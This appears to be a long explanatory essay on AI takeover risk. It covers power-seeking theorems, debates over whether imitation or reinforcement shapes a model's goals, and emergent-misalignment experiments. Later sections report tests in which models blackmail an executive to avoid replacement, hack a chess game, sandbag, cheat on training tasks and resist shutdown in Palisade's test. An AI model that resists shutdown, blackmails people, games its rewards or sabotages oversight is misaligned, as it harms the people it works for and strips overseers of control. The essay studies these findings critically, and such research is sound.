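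Alexander Turner, Shah and three others proved much more general results of this kind. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. In short, a state has high power if an agent that starts there can do well by many different standards.

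The theorems apply to any assignment of rewards, whether or not the rewards were drawn independently, and compare the results of shuffling those rewards among the states. In the small example, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and switching off receives the 3 in only six of them. In general, if one state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state is the more powerful one in at least as many shuffles as the second is. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one.

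Thorstad describes an example from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two places the agent can move between, but in the left room it can't stay in one of them. Going right is therefore best at least as often as going left, and going left at least as often as shutting down. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjectured that agents that care a great deal about the future tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

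The best move can still be one that leads to less power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the move towards more power is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers can arise when a traveller chooses between a northern road to three towns and a shorter road to two of them. The northern road offers more choice, but it is a detour unless the traveller's favourite town is the one that only the northern road reaches.

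### What happens when developers choose the rewards

These results depend on complete ignorance about the machine's rewards. Developers are not ignorant in that way, because they can train a machine to accept shutdown. Suppose each reward in the small example is a random number between 0 and 1, and training adds a bonus *b*, also between 0 and 1, to the reward for switching off. The probability that switching off is best is now

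*b* + (1 − *b*^(*n* + 1))/(*n* + 1)

With three alternatives, a bonus of 0.5 raises the probability that shutdown is the best choice from 25 to about 73 per cent, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 100 per cent. Adding options no longer makes shutdown rare, since even with 99 alternatives, a bonus of 0.5 makes it the best choice 51 per cent of the time. This assumes that training gives the machine a preference for shutdown, including in situations it has never encountered.

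Turner came to doubt how much we can learn about real systems from the theorem. It describes optimal policies, which are the best ways to behave for a given reward, and trained networks are not optimal. He and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to a wider class of decision-makers. But in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that a network trained with rewards need not end up with reward as its goal. If he is right, we can't count the goals a trained system might have by counting possible reward functions.

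Thorstad raises a similar objection about counting. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It would be strange to call him lucky to have these values because someone could swap the numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would greatly increase the number of possible bad value systems but hardly affect the chance that he has one. His values come from his upbringing, and he thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence's values and its training, if it had a fair capacity for moral learning and the training was reasonably good.

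Thorstad also invented a place called Dreamland to show how easily the count can be manipulated. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the machine counts different numbers of sheep, and the machine can never leave once it enters. If the small example has 97 Dreamland states and three ordinary outcomes, the best outcome is in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. So either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as one because they are so similar. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, but notes that it also undermines the original argument. If an agent need not treat different states as separate draws, the number of states it can reach by staying on is weak evidence that it would stay on. For instance, if the three ordinary outcomes all have the same reward,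 staying on is as likely to be best as switching off.

Dreamland is a good objection to inferring behaviour from a diagram, but a less convincing one to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which doesn't depend on counting states. The robot resists shutdown because its goal is to play chess, which it can't do when it is off. The option of counting sheep instead would not change that.

### How strong the convergence has to be

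Even a sound theorem about survival would fall far short of showing that an AI would try to take over. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that certain things would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The argument that AI would take over needs a third, much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

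Thorstad illustrates the gap with money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks most find the prospect unappealing as well as unrealistic. Turner and colleagues' definition of power widens the gap, because it counts an agent as gaining power whenever the agent becomes better placed to achieve its aims. Even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power in this sense.

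The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asked which choices a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would favour. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep the same desires, and keep more choices open for later. He did not find a general tendency for the agent to improve itself or acquire resources, and he thought the tendencies he found gave at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

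The first of Gallow's tendencies is close to the preference for direct control that MIRI's leaders describe, but they expect it to end in disaster and he does not. The disagreement depends partly on how capable the AI is. A weak agent might leave least to chance by cooperating with people, while a very strong one might do so by making sure people had no say. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay that builds on Gallow's work, argues that the case for convergence depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

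### When an agent would choose power by default

Tarsney wanted to defend what he thought was right in the idea of convergence without relying on the special assumptions of earlier theorems. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, interspersed with chance events, and eventually reaches an outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

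To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he generates its utilities at random. The method must treat all outcomes alike and allow every set of utilities except those of an agent that doesn't care what happens. He then asks how often such an agent would choose the position with more power. The answer depends on what "a wider range" means.

| One position gives more power than another if it offers | How a random agent chooses between them |
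|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries and some more | It is more likely to choose the powerful position |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the powerful position |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some more | It is at least as likely to choose the powerful position |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | It is more likely to choose the powerful position |

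Survival fits the first row quite well. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been shut off, and it has other options too. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come closer to the second row, if they help with every goal. An agent that is almost certain to prefer a position will also give something up, or accept a small risk of a bad outcome, to reach it.

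Gallow had warned that power can be defined so that its usefulness is trivially true, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative because they cover survival and information. He thinks it is a more serious limitation that real choices rarely fit the table, since most options open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict what a random agent is likely to do.

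An example with four outcomes illustrates his proof. Suppose an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The boost gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one is certain to be satisfied with the veto, and has a 5/6 chance with the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the veto and a 1/2 chance with the boost. Which option gives an agent more power depends on how easy it is to please, so nobody can predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

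The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it wants with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a useful guide to agents with a good chance of near-total control, unless they would already do very well without that control or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Convergence may be of little use as a guide in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for total control.

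An agent can have near-total control without leaving anyone else worse off. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and are so deferential that any one of them could change the order. In his sense, each has absolute power. Agents become rivals when they want different things and won't give way. He also accepts that an agent might object to power-seeking itself, so no one could be certain that it would choose power. But if nothing is known about its goals, he sees no reason to think such an aversion more likely than an attraction to power. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

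### What survives

A conditional claim survives these criticisms. If a system chooses actions for their consequences, wants an outcome that people could prevent by stopping it, and doesn't mind what it has to do to get that outcome, then staying on and gaining control will usually help it. Thorstad doesn't dispute that power would help with many goals. He questions the assumption that an agent will want power enough, and care little enough about the consequences, to disempower everyone.

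Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that an agent would value a successful takeover more than compliance, but it doesn't establish how much more. Carlsmith's threshold, the odds of success an agent would need before attempting a takeover, depends on that difference. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power concerns what the agent would gain, while Thorstad's bank robbery example concerns how much it already has to lose and what it is willing to do.

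The agents that people might build also meet these conditions to very different degrees. A coding assistant repairing a program has a reason to avoid interruption only until it finishes. An agent with a standing order to increase a company's profits could use more money, computing power and freedom from interference for years, without any obvious limit. Both agents might run on the same language model. Omohundro did not care whether an intelligent system was made from neural networks or theorem provers, and the later debate supports him on this point. The argument covers exactly those systems that meet the conditions, whether they are language models in ordinary scaffolding or machines built on entirely new principles.

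## Imitation and reinforcement as sources of an AI's goals

Whether a real system meets the conditions for instrumental convergence depends on its training. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the source of the system's competence is crucial. He argues that a system that becomes competent by copying people also picks up human motives, but he expects one that relies on reinforcement learning alone to betray its makers whenever it would benefit from doing so.

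### Copying people and learning from reward

In pretraining, a model that observes that the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. Byrnes thinks people have forgotten how strange this is, given that nothing like it happens in a human brain. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarders do, but she doesn't automatically start skateboarding. She takes it up only if she wants to, which is more likely if she admires the skater. A pretrained model writes what people would write without first having to want to, and the habits, beliefs and desires behind their writing shape its output too.

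He illustrates learning without imitation with the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody objects. This gives her no reason to join the queue unless she already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. She may understand Ahmed's wishes well, as a hunter can understand an animal he is about to kill. An agent trained by reinforcement alone would see everyone this way. It would be kind when kindness brought reward, and people could not infer from its kindness what it would do once it could get more reward by other means.

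Byrnes expects this of brain-like AGI, which he thinks will replace language models and won't learn by imitating text, but he doesn't consider it inevitable. Human brains also learn from reward, and he believes evolution built compassion and a liking for norms into that reward, using the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows how to write those lines for a machine. He thinks rewarding behaviour that looks good to people is not enough, because the same reward fits both "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things".

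Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, objects to the idea that imitating people makes a model like them. He compares a language model to an actress behind a mask, since something can predict a person well without resembling that person. Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky is thinking of human prediction, where someone can expect an event and then decide separately what to do about it. Pretraining has no separate decision step, so it leaves no room for an actress with her own plans. This answers the objection for a model straight out of pretraining, but the answer is weaker once later training has rewarded the model for results.

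### How much each stage of training contributes

Byrnes claims that when a current model does something impressive, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He supports this with an example he calls somewhat made-up, in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The later probabilities are in the table below.

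One can measure each stage's contribution in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the chance of success. A stage that raises the chance from *p* to *q* contributes log₂(*q*/*p*) bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Training on people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

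His own figures therefore give 95 per cent rather than 99, though the difference hardly matters for his argument because he was guessing at the inputs. The choice of measure matters more. A user sees the model go from succeeding once in 1,000 attempts to three times in ten, and all of that improvement comes from the two later stages. The pretraining share also depends heavily on the random network's chance of success. If that chance were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, as it might be for a longer proof, pretraining would supply 99.5 per cent of the bits, though the model's motives would be the same. Most of those bits go into producing readable mathematics rather than nonsense.

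He also argues that the later stages of training change the network much less than pretraining does. Training on ratings takes vastly less computing, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. Training on checkable tasks takes more computing than training on ratings, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. He concludes that the later stages mainly favour some patterns from pretraining over others. The rule may fail, he adds, if training on checkable tasks grows enough, and people should then worry more about deception. He also grants that models can depart from human behaviour in unwanted ways, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people act.

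### Why a small amount of selection can matter

Byrnes uses three pie charts to explain how later training could do much harm even if it adds only a twentieth of the bits. The first chart shows a pretrained model's behaviour. A large slice is nice behaviour that stays nice, a thin slice is nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and the rest is incoherent or bad-tempered. The second slice is thin because people who act kindly in internet text are rarely plotting betrayal.

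Training on ratings removes most of the incoherence. Raters can't distinguish lasting niceness from the treacherous kind, so the shares of both grow and their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable tasks, by contrast, strengthens whatever succeeds. If lying or cheating sometimes helps, the treacherous share grows at the expense of the others.

A small but consistent advantage is enough to make a rare approach dominant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruthless approaches to a task start at odds of 1 to 1,000 against decent ones and succeed 10 per cent more often. If training strengthens each approach in proportion to its success, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1 in every round. After ten rounds they are 2.6 to 1,000, and a test could easily miss the ruthless approaches. After 100 rounds the odds are almost 14 to 1 in their favour. This shift takes about 14 bits of selection, less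 than a tenth of what pretraining supplied in the proof example.

Reinforcement can also favor decent approaches and eliminate ruthless ones, if the tasks are built so that cheating fails. The outcome therefore depends on whether developers' tasks reward ruthlessness, and Byrnes admits that some early tasks did so only because of bugs that developers can fix. He doubts that developers can remove the advantage of ruthlessness entirely, because an agent can often do its job better with more resources and less interference, and a model that behaves well only to pass its training would pass. His evidence that the share of ruthless behavior has already grown is thin, and consists partly of reports by heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

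He therefore tells people who expect language models to become superintelligent that getting there would take far more selection for competence and leave internet text with far less influence. That would remove what makes today's models fairly safe. On his account, dangerous systems differ from today's models in the balance between imitating internet text and being selected for competence, and developers could cross the boundary gradually without noticing.

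### How large reinforcement's share has become

Reinforcement learning is taking up a growing share of the computing used in training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) adds up the computing used to build a family of language models from start to finish. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours on specialised chips, or 17 per cent of the total, not counting the computing used to prepare data. According to the paper, the share is likely to grow because models are writing longer chains of thought and learning to use tools, which both increase the computing needed for each training attempt.

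Reinforcement's 17 per cent share of the computing doesn't measure its influence on behaviour. In the models trained to reason at length, generating attempts took most of the chip hours in training on checkable tasks, as Byrnes had supposed. But 17 per cent is still far too much to call reinforcement a light finishing touch. The figure comes from one family of models, and companies that publish less may be spending a larger or smaller share.

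Researchers dispute whether reinforcement only favours patterns a model already has. One group found that a pretrained model given enough attempts solves as many problems as the version trained further by reinforcement, which suggests that the extra training adds nothing new. Another found that reinforcement combines old skills into new ones. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the question using chess, where they could control everything a model had seen and check every move.

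In one study, researchers pretrained models of up to a billion weights on human games, trained them further on examples of reasoning written out as possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 for getting every move right and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also made the model more likely to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though it reinforced some wrong moves as well. Reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed.

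So Byrnes's rule holds less well for hard cases than for easy ones. A behaviour that was "almost absent" was still present, but if it becomes common, it is new in practice to the people it affects. The experiment tests only competence, because chess moves don't involve human motives that reinforcement could weaken.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a computing budget between imitation and reinforcement. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. If large language models behave similarly, developers who only want better performance will use a growing share of their computing power for the kind of training that Byrnes fears.

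### Characters learned from text

A second account shares his view that pretraining is important but differs on what it produces. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a text predictor is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, and that any goals belong to the characters rather than to the simulator. Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic have since developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), which argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant.

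In one example, a model that had only been through pretraining continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. According to the persona view, an AI company's chatbot is the same kind of character as David, and the character's traits explain most of what the chatbot does.

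Imitation explains some behaviour that we would not expect training for helpfulness to produce. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans like sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers wrote the start of a model's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given the model any interest in paperclips. Its training data included many stories about AI systems with secret goals, which made paperclips a likely continuation, so the sentence does not reveal a real goal.

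The view also explains why the old picture of a relentless optimiser fits present models badly. Bostrom imagined an AI that makes the million paperclips it was asked for and then turns the solar system into equipment for checking the count. Language models became excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers of anything. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that they are nothing like Bostrom's AI because they got their abilities by imitating people, who don't behave that way.

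But the same essay warns that training on checkable tasks resembles the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and adopted strategies no person would have chosen. This training may undo any tendency towards human-like behaviour that models gained from imitation. AI Frontiers adds that human-like goals would not make powerful systems safe, because humans compete for scarce resources, sometimes violently, and human-like AI systems could compete with humanity in the same way.

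### Whether the character is all there is

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities and do not claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything. At one end, the network has no aims of its own and only runs the simulation. At the other, it has learned goals unlike anyone's and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals. They recognise that reinforcement can create goal-directed behaviour without human examples to imitate, as it did in AlphaZero, which started from random weights and saw no human games.

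They also describe a case in between. Suppose a pretrained model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers reward it for well-informed answers and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character is lying, because Bob really doesn't know who won. The user is still deceived, and checking whether each character is honest would not reveal this.

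One experiment gives mixed evidence on this point. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered two tasks and said a coin flip would choose between them. Heads meant a probability question about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the preferred task, while its pretrained version usually put the chances near 50 per cent.

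A model that was only simulating the user would have no reason to favour heads. Later training had therefore changed the model even where it was not speaking as the Assistant. But the Assistant itself has this preference, so its traits may simply have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think evidence of this sort isn't yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

They expect that much heavier later training would give models more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character. But they report that the persona view did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when this training grew substantially, which counts somewhat against a rapid shift of the kind Byrnes describes. However, this is an informal impression from people who work on the models, and a shift towards behaviour that only looks nice would be hard to notice in ordinary use.

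### Danger without a single goal

Amodei accepts the persona view but remains alarmed. The pessimists he criticises expect a model trained on many tasks to learn that power helps with all of them, and to apply this lesson outside training. He replies that they assume a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work. Anthropic's researchers instead find models psychologically complicated, with a wide range of human-like motives inherited from pretraining. He adds that training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

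His own worry depends on much less theory. Training produces many strange, unintended behaviours. Some will be coherent and persistent, especially as models become able to carry out longer tasks, and some will be destructive. If a very capable model has a behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive, people are in danger whatever its origin.

He offers several ways this might happen. A model might absorb stories about AI systems rebelling and come to expect that it will rebel too. It might take a moral idea to an extreme, for instance by concluding that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game and has to defeat everyone else to win. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the goal of the scheme.

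The last example avoids several objections to instrumental convergence. Thorstad asked why an agent would want power badly enough to disempower everyone to get it. A model playing a tyrant would seek power because tyrants do, without calculating that power serves a further goal. Such a model could belong to the dangerous class even if all its motives came from human text.

Amodei does not estimate how often an AI's behaviour would be both coherent and destructive, though his argument depends on this not being very rare. Humanity survives people with murderous personalities because others are there to stop them, but he answers that AI systems differ from each other much less than people do. Companies use similar training methods, and perhaps only a few underlying models, so the same fault could appear in many systems at once.

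### Narrow training that changes the whole model

If training selects characters, as the persona view holds, then rewarding one bad act should strengthen whatever kind of character would do it, and the model should also behave worse in unrelated matters. Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most of the effect disappeared when they described the same code as material for a security course.

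The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that answers in the original experiment were misaligned 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated and extended the work. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on each set separately. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly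 more effect than absurd advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it did not come only from undoing that training.

The researchers then used reinforcement, training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an automatic grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers in four fields. The model again became broadly misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned taking on another personality, such as a "bad boy". This result is especially useful for comparing the two accounts because written answers contain a lot of information about the sort of person who would write them, while a score is only a number. If a few such scores are enough to produce a villainous persona, the model probably had that persona already. The result also means that reinforcement can spread bad behaviour far beyond what it rewards, at least when it rewards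 doing harm.

To look for a villainous persona inside the network, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. In pretraining text, the feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

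Nadaf ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller public model. Before any harmful training, he had the model read identical answers from a speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. This gave him a set of directions in that activity that represent who is speaking. Blocking those directions throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking randomly chosen directions made no difference. Adding the speaker directions to the model without harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

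Blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have had nothing to generalise. Another of his results fits poorly with the persona view. When he trained the model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the same code was presented as teaching material. The contrast that first suggested the model was responding to the author's intentions was absent, or even reversed, in this smaller model, although he found a small trace of it in the first step of training.

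### How far the experiments support the persona view

Nadaf's model had already been through its later training, so his directions may not have come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source directly. They identified features that control misalignment in four public models, then searched a million web documents for the text that best matched those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did.

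Training on stories about villains isn't enough to make a model villainous. On the persona view, this may be because the villain in a story is someone else, whereas in a question-and-answer exchange the villain's words become the Assistant's own. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that natural human writing caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

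Other researchers doubt that a change of character is the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, a model may give a malicious answer partly because it has become worse at playing any character. Such a model would be less like a coherent villain and probably less dangerous over a long task.

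*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. In its experiments, misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a handful of good examples, mostly because of the length of the answers in the training data. With lengths matched, researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. This is a reason for caution about a similar finding by Wang and colleagues, who used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

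A single rate of misaligned behaviour can also hide differences in what models do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight public models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

Most of these studies measure how often a model gives malicious answers to short questions. They show that a model's apparent attitudes can change broadly and for surprising reasons, but they don't show a model keeping a hostile aim through weeks of work, which Amodei's argument requires.

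### When the model learns to cheat

In all the experiments above, researchers deliberately taught a model to do harm. Developers would not do that, but they may reward cheating by accident. Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* experiment, which rewarded cheating on real programming tasks, is therefore closer to the situation Byrnes worries about.

Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Amodei says that after Claude cheated, it decided it must be a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. Changing the instruction stopped the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic now asks Claude to cheat whenever it can, explaining that this helps the company find faults in its tasks. Amodei stresses that the tasks came from Anthropic's real training, so critics can't dismiss the result as a product of artificial scenarios.

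The effect of giving permission is better evidence for the persona view than the misbehaviour itself. If rewarding success by any means were enough to make a model ruthless, a sentence permitting the cheating should have made little difference, because the rewarded acts were the same. The effect makes sense if training changes a model partly through what an act implies about the character performing it. Cheating against orders suggests a dishonest character, while cheating on request suggests an obedient one. Marks and colleagues compare training with permission to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

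However, results differ between laboratories. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment. Those behaviours are closely related to cheating and would help any agent that wanted to avoid correction, so Byrnes could fairly cite this result in support of his view. The two experiments used different models and different instructions, and either difference might explain why one company found a general change in its model's character and the other found a narrower change.

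Giving a model permission to cheat also has limits. It keeps learning to cheat from affecting the model's other behaviour, but the model still becomes practised at cheating. It also works only while the model's response to reward depends on what the instruction implies about its character. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to expect that dependence to weaken as more of a model's competence comes from reinforcement. An agent that had learned everything from reward would have no idea of a good or bad person from imitation, so the permission could not work in this way.

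## How present models behave when goals and instructions conflict

Training experiments show how a model can acquire bad dispositions, but not how often the models people use would act on them. To find out, researchers have since 2025 placed finished models in staged situations where an assigned goal conflicts with what people want. In July 2026, a much larger conflict arose by accident during a test at OpenAI.

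### The blackmail test

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send messages unsupervised. In the best-known version, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is about to replace it with another system and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to act on either fact. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

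*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from a post by Anthropic. In them, Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested would at least sometimes take harmful actions, including corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and says it knew of no such case in real use.

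The result looks like a small version of what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. The model had an ordinary goal, a person was about to stop it from pursuing that goal, and it used what it knew to stop him. But the 96 per cent figure comes from one carefully built situation, and it is unclear how far it applies to others.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) review the research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They take the risk seriously but think the methods used so far are too weak to show whether current models scheme. They point out that, in the blackmail study's supplementary material, the researchers admit that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore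 shows that models can produce blackmail, but it provides little evidence about how often they would do so in a real office.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose convincing improvisation of a gangster on stage doesn't show how he behaves at home. The persona view, which treats a chatbot as a character that the network plays, partly supports this comparison. But unlike an actor with a prop gun, an agent that plays a blackmailer and has a working email account sends a real threat.

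According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where its reasoning described the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where its reasoning described it as probably a test. Perhaps the model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, in which case tests like this understate the danger. However, this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control whether the model treated the situation as a test.

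### Missing controls

The chimp in the title of Summerfield and colleagues' paper comes from research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show that apes could learn language. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimp, Nim, would learn to talk. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" ran to 16 signs, but it was a repeated demand for an orange. Researchers in the field had relied on striking anecdotes and had never checked how often such signing would happen by chance.

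Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't use the web. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, which may simply reflect models' tendency to follow instructions.

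Another study had models play chess against the much stronger program Stockfish and counted how often they hacked the game. The count included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but bad players also make unexpected moves. Still, Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's claim about OpenAI's o3, because o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent.

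This criticism is stronger against some results than others. A single transcript in which a model writes something sinister is weak evidence, because a system that picks its words partly at random will sometimes write sinister things. A behaviour that appears in three quarters of runs needs another explanation, and critics can ask whether the instructions caused it.

### The shutdown test

Researchers have studied such conflicts most thoroughly in shutdown tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models work through a series of maths problems and request each new one with a command. Partway through, the models were told that the next request would run a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The model o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction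 to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did.

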